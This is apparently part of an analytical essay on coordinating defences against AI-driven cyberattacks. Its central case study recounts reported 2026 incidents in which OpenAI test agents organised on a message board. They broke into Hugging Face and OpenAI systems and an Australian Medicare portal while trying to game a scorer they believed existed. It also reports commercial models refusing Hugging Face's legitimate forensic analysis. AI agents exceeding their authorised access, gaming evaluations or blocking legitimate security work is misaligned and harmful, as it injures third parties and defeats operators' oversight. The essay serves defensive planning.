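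Defenders had to act jointly where the attacker depended on something that many parties controlled, such as domain names or servers in several countries. But getting individual owners to clean their own computers was sometimes harder than coordinating. The registries agreed in less than three weeks, while millions of computers stayed infected for more than a year, even though their owners needed nobody's consent to fix them. A commander over the whole coalition could not have made those owners act without authority over their machines.

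The Conficker group also knew what to block and by when, because the worm's code revealed which domain names it would use and that the new list would start on 1 April. Later defenders may lack this advantage, since an AI attacker can choose a new way to communicate after seeing what they have blocked. It would still need computing power, and the NCSC notes that attackers now get theirs partly from illegal resellers of access to AI models. The companies that host those models could cut off the resellers, much as the registries blocked the names, but they could not cut off an attacker running an openly available model on its own machines.

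Sharing warnings helps most against an attacker that hits its targets one after another. Suppose an attacker uses a new method on twelve hospitals, one every hour, and the others need four hours to receive and act on a warning from the first. Four hospitals suffer the attack, and the warning protects the other eight. If the attacker instead hits three hospitals an hour, it reaches all twelve before the warning takes effect, and only defences already in place can help. Cutting the delay to one hour would then protect nine of them. Even a one-hour warning would be useless if the attacker struck all twelve at once, but the attacker could not then use what it learned at the first hospital against the rest.

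## How institutions have responded to AI agents so far

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, though nobody had told them to. The agents had to find one another, divide up the work and settle their disagreements, while the two companies took days to work out who was attacking whom. The incident is a rare chance to see how much effort coordination took for both the agents and the companies.

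OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, after switching off some of their usual safeguards to see what they could do. It intended each agent to work alone on its own task. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and on 8 July an agent stuck on one of them left a request for help where other agents could read it. They replied, and the exchange grew into an improvised message board.

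Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from the safety organization Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. That was too much for the investigators to read in the time they had, so they left most of the analysis to other AI agents. Those agents made errors, and the investigators warn that the analysis may exaggerate how well the attackers coordinated.

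### How the agents organized themselves

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The Conficker group's mailing list, by comparison, took about two months to reach 300 people. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one experimental model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

The board had no leader at first. After about ten hours, a newcomer appeared with the same impossible task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder shared its notes and let the newcomer take over the research. According to Wijk and colleagues, the newcomer, as coordinator, sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of their assignments to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

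The coordinator complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts". Duplication was hard to avoid because the board was so crowded that a list of its contents ran to 14 megabytes. One agent set up a separate mailbox for its own messages, but nobody used it. Another agent had the same idea five hours later, apparently without knowing about the first, and others gradually adopted it. As the board grew, other coordinators took over some of the work, and the first coordinator's share of assignments fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to 5 per cent on 11 July. Bolton and Dewatripont's model supports a similar redistribution of work when a hub is overloaded.

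The agents also invented rules for shared resources. An agent could call HOLD to make others wait or VETO to block a proposal, and only an assigned "owner" could change certain files. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner did not answer. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long a teammate had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner thanked it after returning.

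At other times the rules failed. One agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied in time. Another agent found that somebody had changed its work despite a HOLD. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent an order, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. In earlier laboratory tests of agent teams, copies of one model ignored what their partners said.

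Even fast AI agents may have to wait for one another. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents had an attack on one of the company's own services ready at 03:06 on 13 July, but decided to wait for a signal from other agents and carried it out at 08:46. They may have had other preparations to finish, but the delay of 5 hours and 40 minutes is not much shorter than the 6.2 hours that twelve institutions needed in the consent model when all had to agree.

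### Private tasks and a shared mistake

The agents were not a perfectly unified attacker, because each was also trying to pass its own test. Many still put the group first. Agents that had nearly used up their budgets agreed to experiments that could ruin their own results but would teach the others something, and the coordinator appointed recruiters to persuade them. But the agent that first proposed one type of experiment abandoned its own version minutes before finishing, reasoning that the group already had enough evidence and that the risk to its own task was too high. This resembles the reasoning of a small NATO member that leaves the spending to its allies.

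The group's biggest waste of effort came from a false belief that nearly all its members shared. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks. They did not simply submit them, because they thought an automated scorer would examine how each agent had found its answer and fail any that had not used the intended method. They had inferred this from a research paper about the test. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers.

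Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer that did not exist. An agent's run ended as soon as it submitted, so it could not easily try the plain answer and tell the others what happened. The founder also passed on the belief that the scorer existed to the coordinator in its notes. By 13 July the group had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some milestones that no single agent could have reached, but they find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

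This search led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues about the scorer. At 04:38 (UTC) on 11 July, one of them got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal information. Within 26 minutes, agents had posted the company's login credentials on the board. Hundreds dropped their other projects, and more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active there joined in. At 16:07 an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's computer clusters.

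Individual agents made the main breakthroughs, and the board spread them. The agents handled this best-shot task well because they could use each other's findings without approval, whereas the attack they held back for almost six hours needed a decision about timing.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Nobody has explained why. Activity on the board then fell sharply, although the remaining agents kept extending their access. Losing the coordinators may have weakened the attack, but the agents also had less reason to continue because they had learned nothing useful about the scorer by then.

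### What the defenders knew and when

Both companies had software to detect intruders. OpenAI's first warnings came long before the attack. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents in the hacking test, which were again using a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

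On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and brought it down. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and repaired the flaw. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents opened their new board on 8 July.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not then know about the board or understand the significance of agents talking to one another. But the team in May and the responders in June had both seen such messages. Detection had therefore worked, at least in part, but OpenAI failed at the next two stages of a response, sharing what people had seen and interpreting it together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act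 on them.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a system that uses AI to separate real threats from routine alarms. The attack had spread over a weekend, and on Monday 13 July the company locked the agents out. That day it also contacted Modal, a cloud provider, because the agents were working from a machine that one of Modal's customers rented. The two firms presumably began coordinating this quickly because Hugging Face knew whom to call and what to ask for.

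Getting help from the AI companies was harder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from somebody planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, which it ran on its own machines. It estimates that the analysis took hours rather than the usual days. A hospital without the staff or hardware to run its own model might have had to wait for a supplier to make an exception.

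Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It had told the police, but it did not know who was behind the attack or which model the attacker had used. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's report dates this to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

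Two days later, at 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alarm. Agents were now breaking into the company's own cloud systems. Between the alarm and 17:37, when responders began stopping the test, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI still had no reason to connect any of this with Hugging Face.

On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found that account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI said so publicly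 on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

### Delays inside firms and between them

| Delay | Length | Where it arose |
|---|---|---|
| From a team seeing the first message board to a security alarm about it | About a month | Inside OpenAI |
| From that alarm to taking the damaged service offline | 8 days | Inside OpenAI |
| From the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data to locking the agents out | About 2 days | Inside Hugging Face |
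| From the lock-out to a public warning | 3 days | Between Hugging Face and everyone else |
| From the warning to identifying OpenAI's agents | 4 days | Between the two firms, and partly inside OpenAI |
| From the alarm on 19 July to the first shutdowns | 5 hours 34 minutes | Inside OpenAI |

The longest delays arose inside OpenAI, which had a single management and could stop its own test without any other organization's consent. The case is therefore not evidence that putting everyone under one authority would solve the problem. If Hugging Face had been a department of OpenAI, the two might have connected their investigations a few days earlier, but OpenAI would still have lost weeks before the attack.

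The four-day gap between the firms also did little further harm to Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out, but it mattered more to OpenAI. Hugging Face may already have found the server's name when the companies were first in contact, though it may not have. If it had shared the name then, OpenAI would have recognized it at once and could perhaps have stopped the agents before 19 July. But OpenAI had asked only about its own data.

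In some ways the defenders had an easy case. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human investigators. Their owner was a large company that searched its own files, reported what it found and, according to Fortune (2026), contributed to Hugging Face's account of the incident. An attacker running on stolen machines would have no such owner, and identifying it could take much longer than four days.

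OpenAI took longer to find every copy than to stop the test. By 23 July the company had reported that all work with this family of experimental models was shut down. On 29 July, ten days after the alarm, it found and shut down a version it had overlooked.

OpenAI now aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts reach someone at any hour. On-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also plans to specify who may isolate a system and who notifies other affected organizations. It believes the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the staff on call on 27 June did receive an alert and let the test continue, so the rule about pausing may matter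 more than the faster warning.

Such openness carries legal risk. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents. Hugging Face's chief executive had said that he saw no malicious intent, but a company that expects a lawsuit from its victim as well as questions from prosecutors might wait for its lawyers before exchanging information.

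### Three months to tell the Australian government

Notification took far longer in an earlier incident. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days later.

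The direct harm seems to have been small. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent had opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, and *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quoted Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". Albanese objected mainly to the late disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that he complained about it to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations.

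OpenAI may not have known about the breach for some of the 84 days. After July it reviewed millions of past runs by its models, and it could easily have missed a single visit to a statistics portal among them. Still, it did not notify Australia until 52 days after it learned, on 20 July, what its agents had done to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had discovered its intruder within days and could act without waiting for OpenAI, but a victim that doesn't notice a breach can't respond until someone tells it.

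The government may also have been slow to pass on the warning once it arrived. The public learned of the breach two weeks after the agency did, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and text messages showed delays in Canberra. Hollingworth reported that the agents might have compromised three other government systems, whose operators could have used an early warning. Still, governments often have good reasons to investigate before they announce a breach.

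### RAND's Robot Insurgency

In spring 2025, more than a year before these incidents, the research organization RAND began asking officials and analysts to play through a much worse incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played cabinet-level officials on a committee of the US National Security Council, which had to recommend a response to the president.

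In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the committee learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

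The 50 players were split into groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, compared with one person in the third.

In all four runs, the players first argued about who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and thought the United States should mobilize to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents could spread. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time, so the committee had to choose without knowing which response was right.

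Some measures, which the players called "no-regret" options, made sense whoever was responsible. They included protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. Such measures can also give officials more time to identify the attacker. Suppose officials think China and a rogue AI are equally likely, choosing the wrong response does 100 units of damage, and each day of waiting does 10. Acting at once does 50 units of damage on average, so waiting for an answer is worthwhile only if it takes less than five days. If no-regret measures halve the daily damage, the limit rises to ten days. In the Hugging Face case, identifying the agents took nine days from the start of the attack.

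The players also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but doubted that the government could. It did not know which systems were vulnerable, and it would need cooperation from the companies that had built or were running them, some of which were abroad. A remote off-switch might not work on a machine that the attacker already controlled, so some players proposed building physical switches. Others worried about how these would affect security and civil rights.

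Two groups discussed what the public should do and could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to help, if necessary by destroying dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. Players in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have got into much of the telephone and data network, so the government might have no safe way to reach the public, companies or allies.

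Many players concluded that current capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response might be almost impossible against agents that had spread so far. They asked for backup systems, a prepared plan, faster analysis of AI systems and a channel to China set up in advance. Their pessimism about the second turn is weak evidence about real attacks, because the scenario's designers had decided how far the agents would spread. The disagreement over attribution is more informative, because it arose in every group during the first turn, when the attack was still limited.

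### When an incident becomes an emergency

Another RAND study helps explain why a warning such as OpenAI's on 27 June can lead to so little action. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined how governments and companies would handle an AI system that human oversight failed to restrain. They found no common framework for recognizing such an incident and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. The companies' safety policies differed on when to escalate.

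Without an agreed threshold for treating an odd event as serious, each organization has to decide for itself, and each sees only part of the evidence. The people on call at OpenAI knew that agents in a hacking test were behaving strangely, but this may have seemed unremarkable for such a test. Somani and colleagues recommended shared criteria for detection, regular drills, and channels through which employees could report problems. They also suggested that governments consider requiring companies to report AI incidents. This requirement would have helped Australia only after OpenAI discovered the breach.

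Containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Institutions that wait for proof of serious harm before responding could therefore act too late, but responding to any strange behaviour would produce many false alarms.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, simulated a less clear-cut situation in Washington on 8 April 2025. Players received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system. They then learned of signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and later of the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The players represented American bodies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's.

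The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that the players struggled with conflicting priorities, institutional blind spots and uncertainty about which intelligence to believe. One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. His doubt is a reason not to rely on a single detailed plan, but OpenAI's new rule about pausing shows that an organization can decide who acts, and by when, without predicting the emergency.

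### What role-play can show

An exercise can reveal that no participant knows who may order a shutdown, or that two departments have been counting on the same people. RAND's researchers chose the format because they thought it useful for problems whose important parts are still unknown. Some of their players' concerns came up in 2026. Hugging Face could not identify its attacker without help, and the Australian government depended on a private company for information about an attack on its own portal.

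Role-play is much less useful for measuring response time. In Robot Insurgency, the designers decide that a week passes between the two turns, and the committee's discussion has to fit into two hours. Participants don't have to wait for a company to answer the phone or for a minister's plane to land, so the exercise leaves out most of what delayed NATO over Kosovo and OpenAI in July.

These exercises also leave out most conflicts of interest. RAND's players all belonged to one government's committee, so nobody could play a company refusing to switch off its robots or China turning down an offer to cooperate. The Washington simulation had people play some of those parties, but people playing the Chinese government at an American conference may guess wrongly what it would do. Players also risk nothing by sharing information, unlike a real company with customers and shareholders.

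The attacker in RAND's exercise follows a script. By the second turn it has spread around the world regardless of what the committee recommended in the first, so the exercise cannot test whether a recommendation would have helped. Real agents are less predictable, in ways that do not always favour the attacker. In one case, 700 agents broke into a company because they misunderstood how they would be graded, which an exercise designer probably would not have invented.

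RAND ran the exercise four times with different people, which makes the results somewhat less dependent on one group's views, but it recruited many of the players for their knowledge of AI or interest in it and changed the scenario slightly between runs. Its researchers want to repeat the exercise with some players able to identify an attacker quickly. If those groups agreed on a response when the original groups could not, it would suggest that missing information had divided the original groups. If they still disagreed, faster attribution would be less useful than the 2025 players thought.

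## Ways to reduce the overhead and what each gives up

A coalition could respond faster if fewer members had to agree, or if they all ran the same software and followed the same orders. But separate institutions catch one another's mistakes, and most ways to reduce coordination overhead remove some of that protection. A coalition therefore needs to know how much protection its divisions provide before it removes them.

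### What separate judgement is worth

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares ways of combining the judgements of people who make mistakes. In a polyarchy, the organization accepts a project as soon as any one member approves it. In a hierarchy, each level in turn must approve the project. A committee accepts a project when at least k of its n members approve. The same comparison applies to a coalition deciding whether to respond to a suspicious event.

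If each member raises the alarm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of them do so is the sum, for j from k to n, of

C(n, j)·p^j·(1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Suppose each of five institutions detects a real attack with probability 0.6 and mistakes a harmless event for an attack with probability 0.05.

| Alarms needed | Real attacks caught | Harmless events that trigger a response |
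|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99% | 23% |
| Two | 91% | 2.3% |
| Three | 68% | 0.1% |
| Four | 34% | 0.003% |
| All five | 8% | Almost none |

The best number of alarms to require before responding depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Sah and Stiglitz reduce this to a single number, β, which is the odds that an event is harmless, multiplied by the loss from responding to a harmless event and divided by the gain from responding to a real attack. With the figures in the table, requiring one alarm is best when β is below 0.38, two when it is up to about 11, three up to about 306, and four up to about 8,700.

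Suppose there are twenty harmless events for every real attack. If isolating a server does 1 unit of harm when done by mistake and prevents 100 in a real attack, β is 20 × 1/100 = 0.2, and any one institution should be able to do it. If cutting power to a district by mistake does as much harm as it prevents in a real attack, β is 20 and the operator should wait for three alarms. If a mistake would do a hundred times as much harm as a correct response prevents, β is 2,000 and the coalition should require four alarms. It would then miss two attacks in three, so it could not rely on that response as its main defence.

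Adding institutions improves their collective judgement as long as the number of alarms required for a response is adjusted too. Twelve institutions that require three alarms catch 99.7 per cent of attacks and respond to 2 per cent of harmless events, which is better on both counts than five institutions that require one or two alarms. A single, equally fallible defender does not have this advantage.

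Dividing authority among institutions also makes a coalition harder to deceive. If a response requires alarms from two of five institutions, an attacker has to fool or take over two of them to cause a false response, and silence four to prevent a needed one. One captured member could trigger a response if any institution can act alone, or block one if the rule is unanimity, and a captured lone commander could do both.

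### When everyone runs the same software

All these figures assume that the institutions make mistakes independently. If all five use the same detection software and it always gives them the same answer, they catch 60 per cent of attacks and respond to 5 per cent of harmless events, however many alarms the rule requires. If their answers are identical half the time and independent otherwise, then under the two-alarm rule they catch 76 per cent of attacks, down from 91, and respond to 3.6 per cent of harmless events, up from 2.3.

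Shared software can also disable many defenders at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed many of its customers' Windows computers with a small software update. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes it as a routine update meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, a Microsoft estimate cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but the failure disrupted hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

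According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they did not use the faulty file. A hospital that had kept its emergency records on one of those systems could still have read them. Running two systems costs more money because technicians have to learn and patch both, and it adds coordination overhead because different systems are harder to connect.

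### Protection that needs no agreement during an attack

Installing protection before an attack means that no time is spent getting consent during the response. A patched server resists an intruder even if the hospital and the bank never speak. Drexler's preparatory steps rely mainly on this kind of protection, and in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he expects AI to make it cheaper by writing programs along with mathematical proofs that they behave as specified. Another program can check the proof, so the hospital would not have to trust whoever wrote the code. His essay *Coercive Cooperation* extends the idea to states, which would deploy large numbers of tightly constrained defensive weapons and let rivals verify the constraints.

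*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster however AI develops, partly by making its AI industry more resilient and keeping its options open. A state can do much of this without its rivals' consent. Ukraine took a similar step when it moved critical government data and services to commercial data centres abroad, where damage to a building in Kyiv could not destroy them.

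The main weakness is that somebody has to anticipate the attack and pay for protection before it happens. A proof also covers only what its author thought to specify. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) expected AI to improve how software flaws are found and patched, but also to make impersonation and other forms of deception more effective. An attacker that cannot break the hospital's software might phone a technician, imitating the director's voice.

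### Standard interfaces

Institutions can also arrange their work so that they need to communicate less. In 1967 the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three forms of dependence by the coordination they require. Units that only share resources can follow standard rules. A unit that uses another's output needs a schedule. Units that must keep reacting to one another need constant communication, the most demanding kind of coordination. *Secret Weapon* (Lamb and Munsing, 2011) cites his example of a bomber's ten-man crew, whose members had to adjust to each other almost instantly.

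Suppose the hospital installs generators that run for twelve hours, and the grid operator commits to restoring the hospital's power within that time. They no longer have to negotiate when power returns. In the earlier example of the two restarts, the average loss was 36 if each institution acted at its own best hour and 7.2 if they talked first. If generators make it a tenth as important to match the two times, the losses fall to 3.6 and 2.6, so talking first is hardly worthwhile.

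Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark described this approach, called modularity, in their 2000 book *Design Rules*. IBM fixed the rules for how the parts of its System/360 computers would connect, so separate teams could design processors and disk drives without constantly consulting each other. Modularity also makes experiments more valuable. Suppose a redesign is as likely to make a system worse as better, and its owner keeps only the improvements. Dividing the system into m equal, independent parts and trying one redesign of each multiplies the total expected gain by √m. Twelve institutions that each test a new defence would then gain about three and a half times as much as a coalition that had to accept or reject one change for everybody.

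The fixed rules make the response less flexible. An attacker that knows about the generators can try to keep the power off for thirteen hours, and the hospital and the operator may have no practice in improvising together. A published format for reporting attacks helps the bank read the hospital's warnings, but it also helps an attacker forge them. The designers also have to know in advance which parts depend on one another, and two institutions with separate networks may turn out to use the same supplier for passwords.

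### Authority granted in advance

Pre-delegated authority lets an institution act without asking again when stated conditions are met. In the consent model, the average wait fell from 6.2 hours to ten minutes when any one of twelve institutions could act.

In *Fighting AI with AI*, Roberto Baldoni (2026), a former head of Italy's cybersecurity agency, proposes a limit on such permission. He argues that governments should set thresholds beforehand at which a company hosting an AI agent may take narrow, reversible measures on systems it controls. It could revoke the agent's access, isolate its resources, suspend it or put a system into a safe mode. Anything beyond those limits, including entering somebody else's systems, would need government authorization.

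The American government has been more cautious about delegating operations against outsiders. The presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a programme that lets vetted companies spy on or disrupt foreign criminals' computer systems under federal supervision. Two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, can approve these operations after coordinating with each other. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that amounts to a use of force under international law. A company that discovers it is exceeding its limits, for instance by targeting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it immediately.

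This removes the need for approval above the two directors, but they still have to review every operation and approve it in writing, and their procedures must prevent clashes with the work of several other departments. That process is probably too slow against criminals who take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine. The programme also covers only foreign criminal groups, and it is unclear whether an AI system acting for itself would count as one.

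Authorizing an institution in advance to act under set conditions removes the chance for someone else to notice a mistake before it acts. An attacker that learns the conditions could fake them to make a grid operator disconnect its own customers. Requiring a second, independent alarm makes this harder and adds little delay.

### A hub with liaison officers

Foch's command helped stop two armies from separating, but he had authority over little except their movements and reserves. Task Force 714, the American special operations task force in Iraq, had to work with agencies whose staff its commander could not give orders to. Modern War Institute's *Rapid and Radical Adaptation in Counterinsurgency* describes how General Stanley McChrystal reorganized the task force after taking command in October 2003.

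McChrystal's task force, whose main target was al-Qaeda in Iraq, was good at raids but often left captured documents and computers unexamined, and its teams could wait days for information they needed to act. McChrystal sent liaison officers to other military commands and to agencies in Washington. He brought staff from several intelligence agencies together in one place and held a daily video briefing, which by 2007 connected as many as 72 places and thousands of people. Everyone could learn the overall situation, and field teams could then act on it without asking for instructions. A process that had taken days or weeks now took hours or minutes. The task force carried out ten operations against al-Qaeda in Iraq in April 2004 and more than 300 a month at its peak.

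In terms of the earlier models, the briefing reduced the overhead of sharing information, and delegation removed the wait for consent. Liaison officers also knew which facts their own agencies needed, so the agencies didn't have to share everything with each other.

Better coordination accounts for only part of the increase. The task force went from one Predator drone and one helicopter with a camera in 2003 to dozens of surveillance aircraft later, and its interrogation staff grew from about a dozen to more than a hundred. More raids did not automatically bring more security. Lamb and Munsing found that the teams were breaking up insurgent cells that then re-formed, and that their raids sometimes turned local people against them. The teams became more useful once they worked with regular army units, which knew more about the neighbourhoods. The fall in violence in 2007 and 2008 also followed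 payments to tribal leaders and the arrival of more American troops, and Lamb and Munsing could not separate these effects.

The teams reportedly took about four years after the first experiments in Afghanistan to work well, and even then leaders called them "incredibly fragile". An agency could cripple a team by withholding support. If young analysts began to say "we" when they meant the team, their headquarters might restrict what they could see. One failed team in the United States was likened to a bus with fifteen drivers, each with a foot on the brake. From 2008, as Iraq grew safer, agencies sent fewer and less experienced people, and at least one intelligence agency thought information sharing had gone too far.

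These agencies also belonged mainly to one government, so a coalition of firms and states would probably find the arrangement harder to build. It would have to pay for liaison officers and daily briefings through years without an attack. If every member can see the shared information, an intruder in one member's system may see it too. McChrystal's opponents are not known to have read his briefings, but an AI attacker might read all of the coalition's and insert false ones.

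### Automated defence

Software can take over the work of detecting an attack, deciding how to respond and acting. It can block a connection or cancel a password within a second, and it may be the only defence against an intruder who moves to a second machine in 27 seconds. Baldoni argues that defences against machine-speed attacks must be comparably fast, within political limits that governments set beforehand.

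Automation can also spread one organization's discovery to many others. Hours before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft detected destructive software aimed at Ukrainian networks. It warned the Ukrainian government and distributed new protection through its Defender service. Organizations using Defender did not have to agree on a response or write their own.

The 2024 CrowdStrike failure shows the danger of letting one supplier change many companies' computers quickly. Companies had allowed this because new threats appear quickly, but the machines took far longer to repair than to break. A supplier can reduce the damage by sending each update to a few machines first. If it starts with 1 per cent and watches for an hour, a fault like the one in 2024 would crash around 85,000 devices. The other 99 per cent would go without the update's protection for that hour, which matters if an attack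 is already under way.

Automated systems also make mistakes in large numbers. A program that screens 10,000 connections a day and wrongly blocks one in a thousand will cut off ten legitimate users daily. In a hospital, one of them may be a doctor ordering blood. An attacker could cause more of these errors by disguising its traffic as that of the hospital's suppliers, so that the hospital's defences block the suppliers. If the suppliers' software treats the lost connection as an attack and disconnects others, the defenders may spread the damage themselves.

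### AI tools for sharing and bargaining

Some AI tools would make it easier for institutions to work together while staying separate. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes several.

A facilitation system would privately interview between 3 and 300 people, map where they agree and disagree, and propose next steps until it found one with broad support. It could interview twelve institutions in the time it takes to interview one, because it could hold the interviews in parallel. Forethought considers such a system fairly feasible and points to the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system that helped groups find statements their members could accept.

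In automated negotiation, each institution would give its preferences to an AI delegate. The delegates would look for a deal through a neutral mediator and bring proposals back to their institutions. This could help the grid operator work out how much to pay towards the hospital's security. However, theorems in economics show that parties would still sometimes gain by misrepresenting what they want.

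Confidential verification addresses institutions' fear of sharing data. The bank and the grid operator would jointly hire an AI auditor, which would search the bank's records for signs of the attacker, report its conclusions to both and delete the data. The operator would learn whether the same intruder had entered the bank's systems, but would not see any customer's account. Forethought thinks this needs AI systems more reliable than current ones, and that the security required for high-stakes negotiation does not exist yet. Low-stakes trials could start now. A coalition might try the tools on scheduling repairs before relying on them during an attack.

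Hostile AI systems could use the same tools. Confidential negotiation would help AI systems with different owners make secret agreements, and Forethought itself warns that such negotiation could help companies collude or a small group plan a coup. An institution that acts through an AI delegate also gives attackers a new target. A cleverer system might talk a bank's delegate into a bad deal, or recruit it, more easily than it could persuade the bank's directors.

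Forethought replies that people will develop such tools anyway because they are useful, so careful developers should start early and influence which versions spread. It adds that society needs better coordination to resist the groups that might misuse the tools. The argument for starting early depends on how much careful developers can influence others, and Forethought accepts that the overall balance is an open question.

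Negotiation tools would probably help the hospital and the bank more than a unified attacker. The tools are useful to parties whose interests conflict, and copies of an attacker with one goal have little to negotiate about. This argument fails if the danger comes from many AI systems with different goals that are looking for a way to cooperate against people.

A facilitator whose summaries every member can read is much less useful to conspirators than a channel that hides its contents from everyone else. Drexler suggests combining automated redaction, limits on the number and type of queries, fixed periods of access and permission from several parties. The bank could then answer twenty questions about an attack without giving permanent access to its records.

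### A guardian agent

An aligned guardian agent would remove more overhead than any other remedy. It would be a single AI system that shares its operators' goals and has enough authority to defend the hospital, the bank and the grid together. It could immediately recognize that the three events were connected and coordinate the timing of repairs without having to persuade anyone.

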